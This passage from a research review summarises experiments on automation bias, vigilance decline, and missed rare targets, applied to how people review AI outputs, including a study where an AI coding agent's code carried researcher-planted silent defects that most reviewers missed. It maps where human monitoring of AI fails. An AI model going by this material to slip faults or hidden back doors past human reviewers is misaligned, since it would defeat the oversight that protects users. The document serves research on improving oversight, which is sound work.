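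The same gap makes it hard to tell how experience helps. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating much more often when the AI's suggestion was wrong, perhaps because they were less inclined to defer to it. But they may have deferred just as readily when unsure and been unsure less often. A radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion also still has to find the right rating to be scored as correct.

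Some researchers define automation bias in a way that doesn't show whether the AI caused the mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

A 2025 randomised trial extended this work to advice from a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that wrong advice in the trial misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. The comparison group also received a model's advice, but without the planted errors. The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians make worse diagnoses with bad advice than with good advice, and that some training in AI does not prevent this. It can't show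 how they would have done without AI advice.

### The same cases with and without advice

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed 169 psychology students 60 images of fictitious tissue made of dark and light cells. The students had to decide which colour was more common, and so whether the patient had an invented disease. Half of them also saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, while the other half saw none and served as a baseline. The AI was right on 50 images and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells.

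On those ten images, students with the AI made 2.21 errors on average and students without it made 0.69. So students had the ability and the evidence to do the task, and the wrong advice roughly tripled their errors. The standard deviation in the assisted group was 3.17, larger than the mean, which suggests that some students followed the AI on most of the ten images while many rarely did.

In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with the AI kept making its characteristic errors after they stopped using it. Researchers therefore have to be careful about when they measure an unaided baseline, because people may already have learned a faulty aid's mistakes or lost some skill by working with a good one, as endoscopists perhaps have.

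In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues first showed the radiologists five examples in which the AI was right, and told them to look at its marks before examining the scan themselves.

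The AI's wrong advice most affected the three least experienced radiologists, who had at most a year in neuroradiology. Without the AI, they were certain that the falsely marked spots were healthy in 19 of 30 judgements. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false findings instead of 9. Three board-certified radiologists shifted less, from 18 certain judgements to 14, which could be chance. Three certified neuroradiologists were certain in 19 judgements both with and without the AI.

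| Experiment | What the figures count | Without the aid | With the aid failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Events missed when the aid was silent | 3% | 41% |
| Vicente and Matute, students | Images misjudged when the AI was wrong | 7% | 22% |
| Kim and colleagues, least experienced | Healthy spots not confidently cleared | 37% | 77% |
| Kim and colleagues, board-certified radiologists | Healthy spots not confidently cleared | 40% | 53% |
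| Kim and colleagues, certified neuroradiologists | Healthy spots not confidently cleared | 37% | 37% |

Even without any AI, the neuroradiologists had some doubt about more than a third of the healthy spots, because these spots resembled aneurysms. The AI therefore doesn't account for all the doubt that radiologists expressed while using it.

The study suggests that expertise protects people from being misled by false alarms, but it included only three radiologists at each level of experience. It also focused on false alarms, so it offers little evidence about what happens when an AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and weren't much concerned about aneurysms it might have overlooked.

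Two radiologists also told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up on anything the AI marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. They may have judged the scan correctly and still recommended another one. This is an effect of incentives that more skill in reading scans would not change. The experiment cannot separate this effect from automation bias, because the legal risk comes with the AI's mark.

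Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands and said whether anything was wrong before getting any AI feedback. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and could change their answers at each stage.

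The AI had done well in laboratory tests but got only 12 of these 21 examinations right, no better than calling every one of them normal. The feedback still improved accuracy when the AI was right, but it did not help when the AI was wrong or when students judged examinations with a fracture or other pathology. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study.

Recording people's answers before they see the advice gives a baseline for each person and each case, which a comparison of group averages does not. But people look at the image again when the advice appears, and a second look might change some answers even without an AI.

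### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

People also defer to colleagues and to whatever answer is already on the page. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the deference that depends on the adviser being an AI. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check the grade on a piece of student work. Every teacher saw a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposed grade was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the rest that an algorithm had.

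When the proposed grade was harsh, the teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.38 points under the colleague label and 1.58 under the AI label. The error was about 14% larger under the AI label, or 22% (0.30 points) larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the proposed grade was lenient, the final grades were off by an average of 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

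So a machine label can make experts less willing to correct an obvious error, but only modestly and in one direction. Far more of the error had nothing to do with AI. The proposed grade was three points off and the teachers had what amounted to an answer key, yet those who thought they were checking a colleague still left between 1.4 and 1.9 points of error. They may have anchored on the number 5 or thought that wrong answers deserved some credit. A group that saw no proposed grade would have helped distinguish these explanations. The teachers also had little reason to be careful, since no real student received the grade and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity for each completed survey.

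Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh AI grades alone because harshness made the algorithm seem competent. Their evidence on perceived ability is hard to follow. They report that teachers rated human graders as more able whether the grades were harsh or lenient, which would count against this explanation, but also that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability when the grades were harsh, which would support it. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

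### Getting people to check

If people make mistakes with AI advice because they stop examining the problem themselves, making them decide before they see the advice should help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) using "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept a suggestion. They had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

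These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that picks its review software by user satisfaction could end up with the version that lets the most errors through. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

People who decide before seeing an AI's output have to look at the case, but they can still abandon a correct answer afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, the reasons were fairly evenly split between the AI's output having drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their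 first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who is only reassured by the AI has no new evidence apart from its track record, unlike one who sees a shadow they had overlooked.

In the aneurysm study, AI assistance cut the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. Radiologists would probably lose most of that saving if they had to finish an unaided reading before seeing the AI's marks. A hospital could instead ask for an unaided judgement first on only a random sample of cases, which would show how often its staff abandon correct answers after seeing the AI's advice.

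A tight deadline should have the opposite effect to forcing, because it makes independent checking harder. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that recent reviews found automation bias to be more common under time pressure. This evidence is indirect, and Goulas and colleagues think pressure could either increase reliance on an algorithm or prompt stronger independent judgement. Time pressure was not necessary for the effects in the table above. Skitka's unaided students had the same ten seconds as the aided ones, and the radiologists worked faster with the AI than without it.

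Accountability is a popular remedy for automation bias. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society that published the mammography study, that it may decrease if users feel accountable for their decisions. The experiments partly support this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

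Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a simulator with automation that sometimes failed, and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Or careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case making the others feel accountable might not change much.

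*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students held accountable. This suggests that accountability matters most when the aid is poor, though the evidence is tentative because so few students were spread over four conditions.

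Skitka tried several simpler remedies on the flight task, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce errors, even though both were responsible for monitoring. Errors also did not fall when the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction, or when students were told during training that they must verify. Teaching students about automation bias helped a little. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but still missed just as many events when the aid was silent.

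That pattern makes sense if attention is the problem. A wrong instruction prompts people to act, and they can learn to check the gauge first, but nothing reminds them to check it when the aid gives no alert.

Money and effort also affect how much people rely on wrong AI advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. People relied on the AI less when they stood to earn more for being right. Explanations also reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze, but not when reading them took as much effort as solving it.

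Explanations often fail to help reviewers catch wrong AI advice, partly because they add more to read and reviewers may still have to do the whole task to check the reasons. A highlighted route through a maze is easier to check because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall. An agent's report on its work might be similarly easy to check if each claim linked to the exact log entry that supports it.

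People can put in less effort when the AI is more accurate. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one. The drop in effort is expected from Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox, but the drop in accuracy is more surprising, because it means the recruiters' own contribution fell by more than the AI's rose.

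### When deferring is sensible

If an AI is more accurate than a person who cannot tell which of its suggestions are wrong, that person does best to follow all of them. In an experiment that measures only responses to wrong suggestions, this person will appear extremely biased.

In the mammography study, the suggested rating was right for 28 of 40 mammograms, so a radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The published figures, when combined, give scores of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. The inexperienced group would have done better by deferring more. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions, but their larger problem was rejecting a fifth of the correct ones. The very experienced group scored only about one percentage point higher than they would have by accepting every suggestion.

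Likewise, the least experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study found only 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI. They also raised more false alarms with the AI, but the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The radiologists in the study agreed that missing an aneurysm is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, and by that standard it is sensible for a beginner to take the AI's marks seriously.

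People can also defer too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access would have scored much higher if they had followed its advice more often. Doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad, which is a problem of sensitivity. A general warning to be sceptical would only shift their criterion, so they would accept less advice whether it was right or wrong.

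The objection is weaker for other experiments. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, students were right 93% of the time without help on the images that the AI got wrong, which were among the hardest in the set. The AI was right 83% of the time overall, so a student who wanted to be accurate had no reason to follow it. The students may not have known this, because the AI made no mistakes in the first ten images and nobody told them how their accuracy compared with the AI's. But they could have checked its advice by looking at each image.

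Following wrong advice is hardest to defend as sensible in Skitka's flight task. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, so following the aid against the gauges could never improve accuracy. Students with the aid were no better at tracking the target with the joystick than students without it, and they reported just as much effort. If they saved attention by not looking at the gauges, the benefit did not show up in anything that Skitka measured.

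Telling people about an aid's faults may not be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. If they had weighed the advice by its expected accuracy, the warning should have made a large difference.

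In some cases between these two groups of experiments, checking would improve accuracy but takes more effort than it is worth to the reviewer. The maze studies are an example. People checked more when it paid better or took less effort, so their deference was at least partly a response to incentives. Calling it a bias would lead an employer to train reviewers, when paying them for the errors they catch or making checking quicker would work better.

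An employer may also have a different aim from the reviewer. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, the reviewer can defer to a more accurate AI, but then the employer gets very little for the reviewer's salary. A reviewer who is there to catch the AI's rare serious mistakes can't do so by accepting everything, even if the average result is good. That reviewer needs evidence that lets them do better than the AI on at least some cases.

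The aids in these experiments were often wrong. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, the simulated tissue classifier on 17% of images, the mammography aid on 30% and the X-ray system on 43%. To the extent that people defer because checking rarely finds an error, these experiments probably understate how much people defer at work, where an AI may err far less often.

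## Experiments on rare errors and long shifts

Someone who reviews AI outputs for a living may go hours between faults, and could miss one because faults are rare or because they have been watching for so long. The two effects are easy to confuse, since long watches usually involve rare signals. Researchers can separate them by varying the share of faulty items in sessions of equal length, or by keeping the share constant and comparing early items with late ones. The second method may not fully separate them, because a reviewer who has just seen 100 clean outputs may expect fewer faults than at the start of the day, and become less ready to object without being tired.

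### The clock test

During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of the job that the psychologist Norman Mackworth built. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, the share they caught fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and psychologists still disagree about what causes this decline, called the vigilance decrement.

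One explanation for the decline is that watching drains a limited supply of attention. The other is that watching is monotonous, so people get bored, lose motivation and start thinking about something else. The two explanations suggest different ways to stop the decline.

| | If attention runs out | If people get bored | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Help if they are long enough for recovery | Help if they interrupt the monotony, however briefly | Usually help, even when very short |
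| Rewards | Do little once attention has run out | Keep people on the task | Help, but only for a short time |
| Harder tasks | Make the decline steeper | Make it shallower if the task becomes more engaging | Both results occur |

The evidence on breaks slightly favours boredom over exhausted attention as the explanation for the decline in performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's experiments. In a later study, people who paused for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less than people who watched continuously. Half a minute seems very little time to restore exhausted attention, but it could easily relieve boredom.

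Feedback on performance also helped Mackworth's observers, even though it gave them no rest. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) describes an 18-minute task in which sensitivity fell much less among people who received periodic feedback (a standardised drop of 0.40) than among those who did not (1.09). Urging Mackworth's observers to be especially attentive had no effect, and neither did reminding Skitka's students to verify.

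The effects of rewards don't fit either explanation well. Money should not restore attention that has run out, and if people were only bored, the improvement should last as long as the money does. Results on harder tasks conflict partly because tasks can be made harder in different ways. Fainter signals add strain without adding interest and tend to make the decline worse, while more varied targets can improve performance. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which performance stayed steady only at a moderate level of demand, but others have not always replicated the result.

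Boredom also does not easily explain why people find watching tiring. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* raises this objection to the early versions of the account. Some newer theories combine the two ideas by proposing that a person's capacity stays constant, but that the person keeps weighing the value of staying on the task against whatever else they could do or think about. This seems to fit the evidence on interruptions and feedback best. If this is right, some of what looks like fatigue in reviewers is a problem of incentives.

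Researchers also disagree about whether time on task reduces sensitivity or makes the criterion stricter. Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions, and some early researchers suggested that the criterion matters more when items arrive slowly and sensitivity when they arrive quickly. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that people sometimes stop looking. Suppose Ana, the imaginary reviewer who catches 80% of faults and objects to 5% of sound outputs, lets a quarter of the outputs through without looking. She now catches 60% of faults and objects to 3.75% of sound outputs. The usual formulas would put her sensitivity at 2.03 instead of 2.49 and her criterion at 0.76 instead of 0.40, so both seem to have worsened, even though she judges the outputs she looks at as well as before.

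Many experiments could not settle this because people raise so few false alarms in common vigilance tasks that researchers cannot estimate sensitivity and criterion reliably (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies using a different method consistently found a stricter criterion and more lapses of attention, but only one also found a loss of sensitivity.

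### Rare targets

In the clock test, observers can miss a signal by looking away. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, describes an experiment that removed this problem by letting people search each picture for as long as they liked. The pictures somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

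Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "no target" start giving up the search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed in 2007 that people often see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults search for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 10% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. With corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

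Slips of this kind are likely only when people answer quickly. The average response in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took under three seconds, whereas a radiologist usually spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Even in fast tasks, slips don't fully explain the misses, since Wolfe's group found that misses stayed fairly high when people were penalized for answering too fast. But an undo button is a simple precaution for any reviewer who makes rapid, repetitive decisions, such as a programmer clicking through a coding agent's approval prompts, as long as the action can still be reversed.

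*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of later work. This meta-analysis combines 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a condition with targets in 40–60% of displays and one with targets in 1–30%. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity was lower by 0.13 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. So people mostly miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one.

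The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. Constant feedback teaches people how rare the targets are, so many laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for jobs such as AI review, where people rarely find out straight away whether they were right.

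Like the imaginary reviewer Ben, people may be right to hesitate to object when faults are rare. An ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad would miss 7% of faults at a base rate of 50% (the same as Wolfe's participants) and 51% at a base rate of 1%. Missing only 30% at the lower rate would be ideal if a miss were about five times as bad as a false alarm. People can therefore miss many rare faults without any defect of attention. But if a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm, as it may be when an AI agent takes a dangerous action, 30% is far too many.

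Some misses do seem to come from inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, examined how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. The conclusion in the title is closer to the boredom account of long watches than to a deliberate change of criterion. As with Ana, a period of not looking can resemble a stricter criterion in the data, so the two explanations may overlap.

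One kind of fault can be rare even if faults in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who often finds small bugs may likewise miss a deliberately hidden back door.

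### Rare cancers and experienced radiologists

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between professionals and novices, and the shift also appears in clinical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw showed cancer. They missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who was ready to report them.

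The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, and they did not have to fit it around their clinical work. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but interruptions or time pressure could still have caused some of the misses.

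*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) made a similar comparison and added AI support. Three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years. Nobody told the radiologists the proportion. They read all the mammograms first without AI, then again at least six weeks later with an AI system's scores and marks. The study also included the original decisions from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

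The last two columns of this table apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to the published rates.

| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic, cancer rare | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory, half with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
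| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In both studies, readers used a stricter criterion when cancer was rare. Sensitivity changed in opposite directions, but neither change is good evidence about the effect of rarity. Evans's study had only 50 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance. In the Swedish study, the original readers had the patient's biopsy history and reported symptoms, which the later readers lacked, and this may explain the original readers' higher sensitivity.

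The study's best-known figures describe the effect of adding AI, not the effect of rarity. With AI, the share of cancers found fell from 81% to 75%, the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%, and reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. Radiologists call the first two measures sensitivity and specificity, but sensitivity in the sense used in the table went up. The readers' criterion also became stricter, because the researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening and using the AI moved the readers closer to that threshold.

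With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed earlier, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. Since everyone read without AI first, practice may explain some of the changes, especially the faster reading.

If an AI sorts cases by risk before people see them, faults become more common in the high-risk pile and rarer in the low-risk one. A reviewer may then object too readily in the high-risk pile and not readily enough in the low-risk one. Policies that send only an AI's uncertain cases to people, like the one in the section on models, would have this side effect.

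### Does time on task matter in real work?

The most famous evidence that tired professionals decide badly, a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards, reveals little about errors because it had no measure of which rulings were correct. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Hunger or fatigue may not have caused the whole drop. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the cases were not heard in random order, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed with simulations that part of the drop could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer.

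English breast screening provides a much better test. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If readers become less vigilant as they work, both will be least vigilant for the women at the end of the batch. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a randomised trial with 1.19 million women at 46 centres. The second reader read half of the batches in the reverse order, so that no woman in those batches came near the end for both readers.

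The change made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they matched. Earlier records had led the researchers to hope that readers would detect five more cancers per 10,000 women, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from two fewer to four more. At most centres the second reader could look up the first one's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not.

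The trial's remedy for fatigue could work only if readers got worse as they read more cases, and a later analysis of the trial data suggested that they did not. Over the course of 40 cases, a reader's chance of finding a cancer stayed about the same, while the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

The median batch had only 35 cases, which might be too few for fatigue to appear. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore joined up batches that a reader had worked through without a 20-minute break. Detection did not change over as many as 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, which meant fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The recall rate rose again after a break, so compulsory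 breaks could lead to more needless recalls without improving detection.

This analysis was observational, but the researchers dealt with the case-order problem that weakens the parole study. Some readers had gone through the same batches in reverse, so the researchers could check that the recall rate fell in both directions. They could not remove another selection effect, because readers chose when to stop and those who felt tired may have taken a break before their work suffered. The result therefore applies to people who can rest when they want to, and does not show what would happen if they had to keep going.

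Norwegian readers, like the English ones, seem to have become more reluctant to flag cases as a batch went on, but no worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings and estimated that the share of cancers found fell from 88.6% at the 10th case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th, while false alarms fell from 5.2% to 4.1% of healthy women. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.8 at both points and a criterion that rises from 0.21 to 0.33. Unlike in England, the shift meant that readers found fewer cancers. The Norwegian study also left out cancers that both readers missed, whereas the 2024 English analysis included those that came to light within three years.

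This change resembles the effect of rarity, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the model psychologists use for rare targets explains both. In that model, people end each search sooner as a session goes on and want more evidence before they report anything. Readers may start each session slightly too ready to see cancer, then adjust as they read more normal cases.

### Which results carry over

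Trained professionals also apply a stricter criterion when targets are rare, although the clinical evidence is less clean than the laboratory evidence. They show the steep decline seen in the clock test much less reliably. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist has decided, while a double jump of the clock hand is over in a moment. Radiologists can also choose their breaks, and they have more reason to care about the result than someone watching a clock for an experimenter.

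Studies of other jobs partly support this explanation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, and stop when they wanted, found as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. In that setting, a decline appeared only when bags arrived at a high rate. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which people got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. A small study of 16 radar operators fits less well, because it found no decline when researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic.

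Reviewing finished AI work is more like reading mammograms, while supervising an agent as it acts is more like monitoring an automated car. Long sessions should therefore impair supervision more than review, because a dangerous action may be over before a distracted supervisor looks back. They could also impair review if a queue or quota sets the pace. An employer could test this by planting faults at random points in a shift and comparing misses and false alarms early and late in the shift.

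Planting faults could also counter the effect of rarity by making faults more common and giving reviewers a reason to expect them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested a version of this by adding known targets to a search task and telling people afterwards whether they had been right. People missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the rare ones. Planting simple coding bugs may therefore do little to help reviewers find a security hole.

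Planted faults also take up time that reviewers could spend in other ways. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting known cases into a screening task did not improve detection over having two people screen everything. When planted faults work by making reviewers readier to object, they will also produce more false alarms.

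## Experiments with faults planted in code and research papers

Most of the experiments so far asked people for a single judgement about an image or a gauge, so when somebody missed a fault it was hard to tell why. To catch a fault in a program or a research paper, a reviewer has to suspect one, look in the right place, understand what they find and act on it. If researchers plant a fault and record what the reviewer does, they can see which of these steps failed.

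### A coding agent with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded 36 people working with an AI coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. People then ran automatic checks, which the code had to pass before they could hand it in. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. People could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

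In one task, the program had to calculate what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases.

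| How far people got | Cases | Defects that escaped at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required checks | 71 | 6, with no further checking |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23, with only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5, because people tested for a different problem |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5, because people did not see what the evidence meant |
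| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4, because people did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed it | 26 | |

In the two cases missing from the table, people fixed the defect another way, at least once by reading the code. In total, they fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. They recognised another four but could not fix them. Review requires only detection, and the detection rate including those four was 45%.

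In 29 of the 43 misses, people never checked anything specific to the task. If those 29 cases had turned out as well as the 40 in which people made a specific check, there would have been about 19 more fixes. If everyone had understood the evidence they already had, there would have been only four or five more. The estimate of 19 is probably too high, because people who did not think of a specific check may have been less skilled or faced a less obvious defect.

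### Which causes fit which step

Missing information about the task or the code explains little here, because everyone had the requirements, the complete code and a way to run it. But people learned only whether the checks passed, not what the checks covered. Someone who knew that no check involved a refund would have had a good reason to try one. One participant noticed that the supplied example left out a requirement to ignore capital letters, tested that requirement and found the defect.

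People readily found the problem when failed checks warned them of it, but those defects were also much cruder. In several, the program returned nothing at all. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well people would do with a warning about a subtle defect.

The 29 early misses are compatible with three causes. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort, which is a matter of incentives. Another assumed the code was correct once the checks had passed, which resembles automation bias, although no comparison group reviewed the same code presented as a colleague's work. Others may not have known what tends to go wrong in such programs. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, one admitted knowingly accepting output without evaluating it and blamed a lack of discipline. Others said they noticed only afterwards that they had done this.

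Incentives explain the later misses less well, because the five people who tested for a different problem and the five who produced evidence but misread it had all made an effort. More skill might have helped both groups, and so might a tool that showed the expected result next to the actual one.

People who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Skill also helps people repair defects, so more skilled programmers would fix a larger share even if they were no better at detecting them. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

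The effect of time is harder to judge. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that people would have caught many more defects with five more minutes.

The differences between tasks also suggest that a shortage of time doesn't by itself explain the missed defects. In a task about class timetables, the defect merged classes that were merely back to back. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, and only one of 12 fixed the defect. They spent 6.1 minutes on the billing task, and nine of 12 fixed the refunds. The experiment didn't set a deadline for each task, and people decided for themselves when to move on. A shortage of time may well matter under a real deadline, but a fair test would have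 to vary the time at random.

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), people rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so an employer will learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

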